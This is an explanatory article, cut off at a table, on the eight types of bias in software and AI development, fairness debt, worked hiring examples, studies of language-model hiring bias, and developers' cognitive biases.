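# Types of bias in AI and software development, and how to find them in a project

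## The list of bias types and where it comes from

Bias in software development is a systematic tendency that can lead to unfair treatment of a group. It can arise in the people who build a system or in the records, decisions and code they put into it. Software engineering researchers have tried to sort these causes by where they arise, and a list of eight types now recurs in their papers: cognitive, design, historical, model, requirements, social, testing and training bias. The list comes from a literature review that Ronnie de Souza Santos of the University of Calgary and colleagues published in 2024. It applies most obviously to machine learning, where a program derives its rules from examples, but it also covers an ordinary sign-up form with no suitable option for some of its users.

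### Meanings of the word "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error. When a procedure estimates a quantity θ, its bias is the difference between its average estimate and the true value, E[θ̂] − θ. This kind of bias can exist without being unfair to anyone, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy for everyone.

Psychologists use "bias" to mean a fault of reasoning. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) defines cognitive biases as systematic deviations from optimal reasoning, caused by mental shortcuts. For example, an engineer who sticks with an initial design after better ones have turned up shows anchoring bias. Such biases may lead to discrimination, but not necessarily.

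In everyday speech, bias usually means prejudice, a tendency to favour or disfavour people because of the group they belong to. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as learned and often not made explicit. People can hold such a bias without knowing it, or even while sincerely opposing it.

A system can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. Amazon had an automated system for screening job applicants that discriminated against women, presumably because the company's own past hiring had done so. Amazon discontinued it in early 2017. If the system reproduced those past decisions faithfully, it had little statistical bias as a predictor of what the company's recruiters would have done, even though it discriminated. A team that reports "no bias" after checking its error rates against historical decisions may have ruled out only statistical bias.

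A broad definition of bias is the most useful for checking a project. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as a systematic tendency in data, processes or decisions that may produce distorted or unequal outcomes. The paper adds that not every distinction between people is unfair, and that whether one is acceptable depends on the context, the aims of the process, the ethical and legal principles that apply, and the effects on those involved. For example, a haulage firm has a good reason to reject applicants for a driving job who don't have a driving licence.

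### Fairness for individuals and for groups

Software fairness means that software does not treat people worse because of a protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) uses the Amazon case as an example, where sex is the protected attribute and its values divide people into a privileged and an unprivileged group. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, date the first studies that explicitly use the term "software fairness" to around 2017.

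Engineers now count fairness as a non-functional requirement, one that concerns how well a system behaves rather than which functions it has. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) places it alongside reliability, performance and security. The paper also distinguishes individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar individuals, from group fairness, which requires equitable outcomes across demographic groups. Most technical work relies on this distinction.

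Individual fairness and group fairness can conflict. For example, a recruiting tool might rank applicants purely by their years of experience in an industry. Two applicants with ten years each get the same rank, whatever their sex, so the tool meets individual fairness if years of experience are the right measure of similarity. But if the industry hired few women for decades, women who apply will have fewer years on average, and the tool will pass over them more often. The tool doesn't use applicants' sex, so deleting that attribute from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, would change nothing. Raising women's scores until the tool selects both sexes at the same rate would remove the group disparity, but it would give different ranks to applicants with the same experience.

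Much of the disagreement is about what "similar" means. Someone has to decide which differences between people are relevant, because no formula can settle it, and one may reasonably object that years of experience in that industry are themselves a product of discrimination. Nepomuceno and Petrillo report that a system can satisfy several fairness constraints at once, such as individual and group fairness, only under highly specific conditions. AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit, offers over 70 fairness metrics. A claim that a system "is fair" is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies which definition the system meets and for whom.

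### The development lifecycle and fairness debt

The development lifecycle is the series of stages in making software: requirements (deciding what the system must do, and for whom), design, data and training, testing, and release and maintenance. A project without machine learning has no training stage. Nepomuceno and Petrillo stress that bias can enter at any stage, and it can then carry over into later ones. In an example from Broccia and colleagues, an unaddressed requirements bias may turn into design or testing bias. If nobody writes down that some users are blind, the designer has no reason to make the interface work with a screen reader, and the tester has no requirement to test against.

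De Souza Santos and colleagues borrowed the metaphor of debt to describe what happens when a team leaves such a problem alone. Programmers have used the term "technical debt" since the 1990s for the accumulated cost of the rework that follows when a team picks an easier, limited solution over a better one that would take longer. The principal is the cost of removing the shortcut, and the interest is the penalty to the project while the shortcut remains. Researchers later added social debt, which builds up through bad communication and unresolved conflicts and leads to lower morale and lost knowledge.

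Fairness debt extends the idea to people outside the project. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, define it as a collection of design, implementation or managerial decisions that bring short-term benefits but make later changes costly or impractical, with significant effects on society. For example, a practitioner quoted in de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, warned that removing the colour from every image gives a team a working system now but "could become a problem" later. The shortcut saves the team time, but undoing it means finding new images and retraining the model. Until somebody does so, anyone for whom the simplified model works badly bears the consequences.

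Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, reduces technical debt but will rarely be enough for fairness debt. The Calgary group lists both technical remedies, such as auditing algorithms and improving the handling of datasets, and social ones, such as training staff to recognise discrimination and widening the range of people on the team.

The debt metaphor has weak points. A borrower normally pays the interest, but an applicant rejected by a biased system bears the harm of decisions the team made, so the team feels less pressure to repay the debt. The metaphor also fits some of the eight causes better than others. Postponing a fairness test is a shortcut with an obvious short-term benefit. An unequal society or a century of skewed records existed before the project, and nobody on the team chose it, though the team can choose to build on it without examining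 it. The group has also changed how it uses the term. In its 2024 papers, the debt is the decisions themselves, while in the bias-smells paper it is their long-term consequences. Someone checking a project is better off recording the unresolved causes, because the consequences may not show until after release. The 2024 review left quantifying fairness debt to future research, so nobody should expect the check to produce a figure.

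### How the review produced eight types

The review was a scoping study, a kind of literature review that maps what researchers have written about a topic without combining their results into an estimate. De Souza Santos and colleagues searched selected software-engineering conferences and journals by hand for the years 2014 to 2023 and selected 39 studies. They coded the causes of unfairness named in these studies by labelling the relevant passages and grouping similar labels. Four researchers cross-checked the papers and settled disagreements in meetings. They also listed effects of unfairness, from legal trouble to psychological harm, and grouped examples under ageism, classism, racism, sexism and xenophobia.

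The review lists the types alphabetically. The table orders them roughly by when they enter a project, with the stages inferred from the definitions.

| Type | Definition | Where it enters | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Unequal structures and norms in the surrounding society shape the software and its results | Before the project, and throughout it | 2 |
| Historical | Past events, records or legacy systems carry old discrimination into new decisions | Before the project, through inherited data and code | 3 |
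| Cognitive | Developers' preconceived judgements or attitudes sway their decisions or hide problems from them | Every stage | 5 |
| Requirements | Specifications omit the needs of some groups or give them low priority | Requirements | 3 |
| Design | Preconceptions or technical preferences lead to an architecture or interface that favours some users | Design | 14 |
| Training | The data from which a model learns misrepresent people or groups | Data and training | 10 |
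| Model | The form, objective or settings of a model produce systematic error | Data and training | 9 |
| Testing | Tests that ignore fairness or the variety of users let unfair behaviour through | Testing | 3 |

The counts add up to 49, so some of the 39 studies named more than one cause.

Several of the definitions are broader than their names suggest. Training bias covers data that over-represent one group, describe some people incorrectly, or come from a source that was already biased. Historical bias includes discriminatory choices in earlier software as well as in old records. The review's examples of social bias include hiring practices that leave some groups out of development teams and algorithms that learn from biased datasets, though the second example could as easily go under training bias. Because the types overlap, sorting a real problem into one of them takes further rules.

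Later papers also narrow the definitions in different ways. The original review defines testing bias as unfair behaviour that goes undetected because the team has no fairness-focused testing strategy. The de Souza Santos and colleagues paper on team diversity narrows this to testing that is insufficiently representative of users, and Broccia and colleagues narrow it to validation that overlooks fairness metrics. A team could pass under one of these definitions and fail under another. For example, it might recruit a varied panel of testers but never compare the results between groups, or compute a fairness metric on test data that hardly include the group at risk.

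### Why lists of six, seven and eight circulate

Most of the shorter lists abbreviate the full list of eight types. The study of bias smells by de Souza Santos and colleagues lists six in its background section, leaving out design and testing bias, but its interview questions for practitioners cover all eight. The introduction to the team-diversity paper lists five, one of them labelled simply "technical", about a page before the paper defines the full set. Broccia and colleagues, who work in a different group, also list eight.

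A list of seven types leaves out model bias, although it was in the original list and was one of the types named most often in the reviewed papers, appearing in nine studies. Most likely, people count it as training bias, since both concern how a model comes to behave as it does, and the team-diversity paper defines model bias partly through errors in "training processes". Keeping the two separate helps a team choose a remedy. If the data are at fault, the team needs other data, but better data may not correct a fault in what the developers told the model to optimise.

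*Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) gives an unrelated list of seven "computational" bias types in the AI lifecycle. This list also includes historical bias, but it has a separate entry for measurement bias, which the eight do not. The paper's example of measurement bias is the use of past school performance as a proxy for the abilities of students who could not take proper exams during COVID-19. Two reviewers who both say they went through "the seven types" may have checked different things.

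"Social bias" and "societal bias" name the same type. The 2024 review and most of the later papers use "societal", while the interview guide for the bias-smells study uses "social" in the same place in an otherwise identical list. Two similar terms mean something else. "Social debt" concerns relations within a development team, and one classification of cognitive biases in software engineering has a "social" family, whose example is the bandwagon effect, the tendency to adopt a view because others hold it.

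A longer version of the review appeared in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2025, with the phrase "Building a Research Agenda" in its title. It keeps all eight types under the same names and changes the definition of fairness debt only slightly, with a new phrase about "long-term challenges". The main addition is a research programme with six goals, including better tools for practitioners and a search for observable signs of bias. The group also complains that software engineers tend to see fairness as a matter of datasets and disregard the other sources of bias. This is perhaps the best argument for having a list, since a team that looks only at its data covers just one or two rows of the table.

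### What the counts measure

The last column of the table counts the papers that named each cause of bias. These counts are not evidence that design bias is the most common problem or that social bias is rare, because researchers have their own reasons for naming one cause over another. An engineer who proposes a way to repair a model will naturally name the model or its data as the cause. Unequal social structures are harder to fix with code, and scholars who study them mostly publish outside the software-engineering venues that the review searched.

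Of the 39 studies, 22 concerned testing, but the reviewers coded only three to testing bias. A paper that presents a new method for finding unfair behaviour is about testing, but it counts towards testing bias only if it also identifies inadequate tests as a cause of unfair software. A bias type can therefore have a low count even when many of the studies concern the subject it is named after.

Fifteen of the 39 studies gave no concrete example of the discrimination they meant to address, which de Souza Santos and colleagues took as a sign of a disconnect between technical research and its effects on society. They also found no examples of some forms of discrimination known from other fields, including homophobia, transphobia and sizeism. They name their manual selection of venues as the review's main limitation, but defend it as a way to concentrate on the most relevant work.

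Nepomuceno and Petrillo sorted bias into only three kinds in their review, and their results are quite different. They searched the Scopus database for computer-science papers containing both "software" and "fairness", updated the search in September 2025, and got 1,722 records. Screening and selection reduced these to 87, and following citations added eight, for a total of 95. They counted 64 studies for model bias, 34 for data bias and 13 for user bias. Model bias therefore appears in about two thirds of their studies, against less than a quarter (9 of 39) in the 2024 review. The different samples may explain some of the gap, but the categories probably matter more, because with only three, much that the longer list would put elsewhere has to go under "model". Nepomuceno and Petrillo also found that researchers have focused less on early-stage interventions and the root causes of bias,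 which may help explain why requirements bias has only three studies.

To learn how often each type occurs, researchers would have to examine a representative sample of software projects for all eight types in the same way. The closest to this are the interviews for the bias-smells study, in which de Souza Santos and colleagues named the eight types to professionals and asked whether they had observed them. But the 25 participants came from four projects at one company, chosen because people were available and the company was willing. The study also reports recurring warning signs, not frequencies, so a low count is not yet a reason for a reviewer to skip a type.

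The list's repetition in later papers is also weak evidence for it. The 2024 interview study reports on 22 professionals and the bias-smells study on 25. Both held their interviews between June 1 and July 5, 2024, evidently about the same four projects. The team-diversity paper, also with 25 interviews about four projects at a company in Brazil and Portugal, seems to draw on the same material. De Souza Santos is the first author of all three. In the bias-smells paper, the group acknowledges that two of its members had introduced the concept of fairness debt and that this may have influenced how they read the data.

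Broccia and colleagues come closer to an outside trial. They used the eight causes as prompts to look for places where two organisations' recruitment procedures might treat applicants unfairly. They found that the prompts were not enough on their own, because an analyst also needs detailed knowledge of the process, which has to come from the people who work in it.

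## Social and historical bias in what a project inherits

Every project starts with things its team did not make, such as old data, old code and the labour market the team was hired from. Two of the eight types of bias enter this way. Social bias comes from the current structures and norms of society, and historical bias comes from the records, legacy systems and past decisions that the project takes over.

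If the team discarded everything it inherited and started recording again, historical bias would disappear with the old records, but social bias would reappear in the new ones.

### Present structures and old records

Social and historical bias both played a part in CrimSAFE, an algorithm that scored would-be tenants in the United States. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* reports that it illegally screened out a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants because of their criminal records, and that police are much more likely to stop and target members of these groups. The policing is social bias, which continues today and is outside any software team's control. The records of past arrests are historical bias. A landlord who ignored arrests more than ten years old would remove some of the historical bias, but new arrests would still come from the same kind of policing.

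Software can inherit historical bias even without machine learning. A bank that replaces its loan software may carry over a rule that deducts points for a gap in employment. If the people who wrote the rule never thought about parents who stop work to raise children, the new program will put those parents at the same disadvantage as the old one did, although nobody on the present team chose this.

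Social bias also affects who gets to build software. De Souza Santos, Freire and colleagues (2024), in *Software Fairness Debt*, warn that products may fail to meet the needs of groups that biased hiring keeps out of the team. Such hiring can sustain itself, because the people a company hires help to choose the next ones and may prefer candidates like themselves (affinity bias). *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models this process mathematically and proves a minimum loss that no selection method can avoid, even if it knows the exact form of the bias. The model is simplified, since it lets the hiring committee grow forever. A reviewer can treat a team's make-up as a warning sign, but not as proof that the software is unfair.

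### How past decisions become new ones

Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and half of each group is qualified. Past managers hired 60% of the qualified people in group A, 40% of those in group B, and nobody unqualified. They therefore hired 300 people from group A and 200 from group B, so group B's hiring rate (20%) is 0.67 times group A's (30%). US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). This firm meets both conditions.

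The firm now trains a model to predict from an application whether the managers would have hired the person. The label is "hired" or "not hired", so 300 qualified people from group B are labelled "not hired", just like the unqualified applicants. The sample includes every applicant and has no clerical errors. An accurate model will give a qualified applicant from group A a 60% chance, a qualified applicant from group B a 40% chance, and an unqualified applicant no chance. Its average prediction is 30% for group A and 20% for group B, so the ratio is again 0.67.

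This assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. If its only input were the applicants' qualifications, it would give every qualified person a 50% chance and the gap would vanish. But real applications contain many clues to a person's group, such as names and club memberships, so a team can seldom rely on the model being unable to distinguish them.

More data of the same kind won't help, because a larger sample reduces random error and the managers' error was systematic. With 500 qualified applicants from group B, the model can estimate the managers' hiring rate to within about four percentage points. Increasing the sample to 500,000 narrows that margin to a small fraction of a point, but the estimate still settles on 40%, the rate at which the managers hired these applicants.

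Testing the model against the same records won't reveal the problem either. Suppose the firm wants a yes or no for each applicant and picks the rule that agrees most often with past decisions. Among qualified people in group B, rejections outnumber hires by 300 to 200, so rejecting all of them matches more past decisions than accepting them all. A rule that accepts the qualified people in group A and rejects everyone else matches 1,600 of the 2,000 decisions, or 80%. The correct rule, which accepts every qualified person in both groups, matches only 1,500, or 75%.

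Blum and Stangl (2019) model the general case in *Recovering from Biased Data*. A biased labeller marks some deserving people in a disadvantaged group as undeserving. If the labeller does this to more than half of the deserving people in the group, the classifier with the lowest error on those records rejects them all. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, so a shortage of examples can't be the cause.

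### When the output becomes the next record

Firms usually hire the applicants with the highest scores. If the firm instead treated the scores as odds in a lottery, it would again hire 60% of the qualified people from group A and 40% from group B, and the new records would look like the old ones. Suppose it hires the highest scorers, another 1,000 people from each group apply, and it again has 500 places. The 500 qualified people from group A all rank above those from group B, so they take every place. The firm then adds these decisions to its records, retrains the model and repeats the process.

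| Decisions in the training data | Qualified people hired, group A | Qualified people hired, group B | Ratio of overall hiring rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers' decisions | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Plus one round of the model's choices | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Plus two rounds | 87% | 13% | 0.15 |

Half of group B is still qualified throughout, and only the records have changed.

In this version the firm records rejected applicants as "not hired". A firm might instead record job performance, which it can observe only for the people it hires. If it hires nobody from group B, it gets no evidence that its low estimate of them was wrong. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one of five kinds of feedback loop. In another, the decisions change who applies or uses the system. People from a group with low admission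 rates may stop applying to a college, and people whose accents a speech recogniser handles badly may stop using it, so that its later training data come only from people whose speech it already recognises.

Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can also reduce bias. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested one way to do this in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), using applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Their first model selected the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, and they updated it with the results for those it selected. It would have cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%. Their second model gave extra credit to applicants whose predictions were uncertain, to gather more data on them, and would have raised the share to 24.3%.

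The second model achieved this with only a small loss in quality. Li and colleagues estimate that the company would have hired 27% of the people this model selected, compared with 32% for the first model and 10% for human recruiters. These estimates rely on assumptions about people the company never interviewed. They also measure quality mainly by whether the company would hire someone, and that judgement may be biased. Even so, the results are a good reason to reserve some interviews for applicants about whom the records contain little evidence.

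The list of eight types has no entry for feedback, although *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) treats it as a separate family of bias. A reviewer using the list can record feedback under historical bias, since the next project inherits the system's output.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known real case is Amazon's discontinued recruiting tool. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. Amazon's team had been building programs to review résumés since 2014. It created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars.

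By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool for rating job applicants was not gender-neutral for technical jobs. Amazon had trained it on résumés from a ten-year period, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the tool neutral to the terms it had found, but the tool could still have discriminated in other ways.

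The Amazon case is less clear than the worked example. Dastin doesn't specify whether the models learned from Amazon's hiring decisions or only from the résumés people had sent in. If they learned only from the résumés, the fault may have come from who applied, which reflects social bias in the industry as much as Amazon's past decisions. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so discrimination may not have been the only reason to close the project. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

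### Recent tests of automated screening

Some commercial products use a company's current staff as the standard for judging applicants. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model with at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random people from its database as negative ones. If past managers had favoured one group, the model could reproduce that preference.

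Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But of the 772 positions with enough data to examine separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even though the company had tried to remove bias from every model. These results show that a reviewer should calculate the ratio for each job as well as for the whole system, although the study doesn't establish that the choice of employees caused the gaps.

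A team that screens applicants with a general-purpose language model inherits the text the model learned from and any adjustments its maker made afterwards. The team usually can't inspect either, so it has to test the model's behaviour. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen such models on about 6,000 real US job postings. For each posting, they made four pairs of fictitious candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

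The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, produced a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. None of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favoured women. They suggest that the reversal came from changes in how companies adjust their models after the initial training. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their study included only one model from 2023.

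A gap in percentage points can be misleading without the overall rate. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of candidates, so despite its racial gap, the ratio between the groups' rates is about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku answered yes for only about 25%, and its rate was 5.8 points higher for women. This means roughly 22% of men and 28% of women received a yes, a ratio just below four-fifths.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and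 role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions had descriptions such as "decisive" and the female versions had ones such as "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both studies, favoured women by 1.85 points when choosing whom to interview, but as a recruiter it estimated $899 more for the male versions. A reviewer therefore has to test the output that the project will use.

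The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. "Agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded signals of exclusion lowered those of non-White candidates. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, so their more reassuring results may not carry over to a system that reads full advertisements.

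### Questions to ask about a record

A reviewer should start by finding out who made the recorded decisions. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, applications went at random to recruiters who differed in how readily they granted interviews, so a rejection depended partly on who read the résumé. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. If a project's records identify the decision-makers, the reviewer can compare their selection rates for each group. A gap between groups that comes mostly from a few managers suggests a problem with their decisions, though they may have hired for different jobs.

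The reviewer should also check which rules applied when the decisions were made. If a firm dropped its degree requirement in 2020, "not hired" in a 2018 record may mean only that the applicant had no degree. Another check is what event the record captures. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, where police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. A model trained on arrests would wrongly rate that group as more dangerous. Similarly, in legacy code, the reviewer should ask why each rule exists and whether the reason still holds.

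People missing from the record are harder to identify because they leave no rows to inspect. Some never applied, and others have no recorded outcome because the firm turned them down. Ahmad and colleagues point out that such gaps are rarely random and that marginalised groups are more likely to be absent. Comparing the applicants with census or labour-market figures can reveal that a group is underrepresented. The records may also lack the protected attribute. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, so nobody could check directly how the models treated them.

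If the answers cast doubt on the labels, the most direct remedy is to replace them. The firm in the worked example could remove names and other clues from all 2,000 old applications and have independent assessors judge whether each person was qualified. Among the people the managers rejected, they would find 200 qualified people from group A and 300 from group B. Reweighting the data so that some records count for more in training takes less work, but the team still needs some idea of how the records are wrong.

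### Whether to mirror the world or correct it

People have long disagreed about whether a system should reproduce the world as the records show it or correct for past injustice. Part of the difficulty is that the same records can arise from different circumstances. If only 30% of group A and 20% of group B had been qualified, and fair managers had hired everyone who was qualified, the hiring rates would be the same as in the worked example.

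People therefore have to make an assumption about the data. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) uses "what you see is what you get" for the assumption that the recorded attributes are essentially the real ones. The opposing assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the attribute that matters, so any difference in the records comes from how people made them.

The argument for mirroring is that predictions are useful only if they are accurate, and that correcting them requires someone to decide how much to adjust and who will be worse off. This argument has political support in the United States. In 2024 Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring. President Trump objected in a December 2025 executive order that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results", according to KUNC's *Trump cites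 Colorado in new executive order* (2025). Colorado has since narrowed the law, but the Federal Trade Commission does not think this goes far enough, according to the title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

On the other side, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) endorses the view that in an unjust society the question is whether algorithms "should accurately reproduce inequality or work to change it". *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) proposes that a system should predict the decision a person deserved instead of the one recorded. If that is possible, fairness and accuracy no longer conflict. But it is hard to work out what people deserved when the only evidence is a record of how others treated them.

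Much of the dispute depends on whether accuracy means matching past decisions or identifying who is qualified. In a variant of the worked example, the managers hired all 500 qualified people in group A but still only 200 in group B. The rule that best matches the records accepts the qualified people in group A and rejects everyone in group B. It agrees with 90% of past decisions but is right about who is qualified only 75% of the time. Blum and Stangl studied a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of each group's recorded hires. The best rule that satisfies this constraint accepts every qualified person in both groups. It agrees with 85% of past decisions and is right about who is qualified 100% of the time.

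Here the constraint removes a false result. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes a similar argument about predicting reoffending, where rearrest data exaggerate racial differences. But Blum and Stangl's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, including that both groups are equally qualified and that the records for group A are sound. The original example fails the second condition because the managers also turned away 200 qualified people from group A. Under the constraint, a rule that rejects everybody would match those records as well as the correct rule does.

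If past injustice has left real differences between groups, for example because one group went to worse schools, data that reflects those differences can be accurate about qualifications and still pass the injustice on. No statistical test can show whether an employer should accept the gap, adjust its selection or pay for training. A reviewer can at least insist that the team write down what it has assumed about the groups and what evidence it has.

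The answer may also differ between uses of the same system. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates tests of facts from tests of values, and argues that ignoring real differences between groups can be a fault. For example, a system should correctly state that the US military draft applies only to men. Likewise, an economist forecasting women's earnings needs a model that reflects the existing pay gap, but an employer should not use that forecast to set a woman's salary.

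## Cognitive bias in developers' judgement

People make many judgements while building software, including whether to reproduce past decisions or correct them. Cognitive bias covers faults in these judgements. Researchers use the term in two senses, and most of the evidence concerns the sense less related to fairness.

### Errors of reasoning and attitudes towards people

In the fairness-debt list, de Souza Santos and colleagues use "cognitive bias" mainly for developers' attitudes, which Broccia and colleagues call "subjective assumptions". For example, a developer who assumes that old people don't bank online may see no reason to offer larger text.

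Psychologists also use "bias" to mean faulty reasoning. A developer who underestimates a job because the customer happened to mention a low figure is biased in this sense, even without holding any attitude towards a group of people.

Most software engineering experiments on bias study errors of reasoning. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, by Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, reviews 65 articles published between 1990 and 2016 and identifies 37 biases. The most common were anchoring (26 articles), confirmation bias (23) and overconfidence (16). Stereotyping is not among the 37. The closest is representativeness, the tendency to fit a thing into a stereotype based on a few features, but the articles applied it to test cases and code, not to users.

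The two kinds of bias can reinforce each other. If few people over 70 use the bank's website, the developer may take this as proof that the assumption was right, when in fact the small text put them off. A reviewer should still record the two biases separately, because they need different remedies. A workshop on estimating will hardly change anyone's view of old people, and training about prejudice gives a developer no particular reason to consider a second design.

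### Four errors and the users they could harm

Mohanani and colleagues describe how reasoning errors lead to defects, poor estimates and weak designs. They don't trace the effects on particular groups of users, so the harms in the following examples are hypothetical.

Anchoring is the tendency to stick too closely to an initial value or idea. Developers who reuse an old design or database query tend to carry over its errors and parts the new system doesn't need. If a team bases its sign-up form on one made for British customers, it may keep the required surname field, which would prevent people with only one name from registering.

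Confirmation bias makes people pay too much attention to evidence that supports what they already believe. In debugging, it can lead a programmer to the wrong cause of a failure. Suppose people with strong regional accents complain about a voice assistant whose developers are sure that the speech recognition works. If the developers look only for faulty microphones, they will probably find a few, and the speech recognition will still fail for those users.

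Availability bias is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Mohanani and colleagues give the example of choosing a familiar programming language over a more suitable one. A developer deciding which phones an app must support may likewise think of the phones their colleagues carry. If the app is for claiming welfare benefits, this could shut out the poorest claimants, whose phones are older.

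Fixation means concentrating on one aspect of a situation and neglecting the rest. A developer set on making a login more secure might cut the time allowed for typing in a code to 20 seconds. This would lock out some people with tremors or poor eyesight, even though the login would pass every security check. Designers can also fixate on anything labelled a requirement in a document.

These categories overlap a good deal. Mohanani and colleagues suspect that several of the names describe the same mental process, and when two of them sorted the biases into families, they agreed only 55% of the time. It is therefore more useful for a reviewer to record what the developer overlooked and who could be harmed than to settle whether the surname field was a case of anchoring or fixation.

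### How often developers show these errors

Most of the empirical studies in the mapping study were laboratory experiments. In *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, a study first published in 2020, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues instead watched ten developers at a US start-up during a normal working day. In sessions of up to an hour, the developers said aloud what they were thinking. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or editing code, and marked those that showed a bias. They also marked "reversal actions", which the developer later had to undo, redo or discard.

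The study found a bias in 953 of 2,084 actions (45.7%). Developers later reversed 759 of these (79.6%), compared with 345 of the 1,131 other actions (30.5%). Biased actions therefore made up 69% of all reversed actions. The paper's abstract states that about 70% of all actions involved a bias, which seems to be a misstatement of this figure.

One developer needed data from a table but didn't know how to write the query, so he decided to collect the data by hand, which seemed easiest. After 18 minutes he gave up and decided to learn to write the query.

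The link between bias and reversal looks strong, but the researchers had to infer the biases from what people did and said. An action is easier to call biased if it was later reversed, so their judgements may have exaggerated the link. They also couldn't measure how often a bias had saved work. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering: Debiasing through Reconception* (Hietala and Turhan, 2025) points out that mental shortcuts often help people decide efficiently when they have too much information to consider.

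### Developers working with language models

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of observation with developers who used language models. Chattopadhyay also worked on this study. The researchers watched seven students and seven professionals for an hour each, working on their own projects with whichever models they liked. All 14 used a chat window for at least some of their requests. The researchers recorded 2,013 actions, 808 of them interactions with a model, such as writing a prompt or adopting a suggestion.

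The team first applied the ten categories from the earlier study, but these did not explain the reversals well. They then collected 239 biases from the mapping study and Wikipedia. With a cognitive psychologist, they selected the 90 that seemed relevant and grouped them into 15 categories. The table shows how often each category occurred in interactions with a model. One interaction can count towards several categories.

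| Category | What the developer does | Interactions | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Takes a quick result despite later costs | 156 | 29% |
| Suggester preference | Trusts a suggestion because a machine made it | 102 | 22% |
| Familiarity preference | Keeps to known tools and methods | 89 | 28% |
| Memory bias | Uses whatever is recent or easy to recall | 80 | 33% |
| Belief confirmation | Favours answers that match prior beliefs | 77 | 34% |
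| Fixation | Holds on to a first assumption | 76 | 43% |
| Optimism or pessimism | Expects too much or too little | 41 | 37% |
| Self-preference | Overvalues their own code or judgement | 31 | 39% |
| Humanization | Treats the model as a person | 14 | 21% |
| Risk avoidance | Puts certainty before the best result | 12 | 17% |
| Narrative preference | Attends to one side of the matter only | Under 10 | – |
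| Generalization | Judges a whole class by one case, or the reverse | Under 10 | – |
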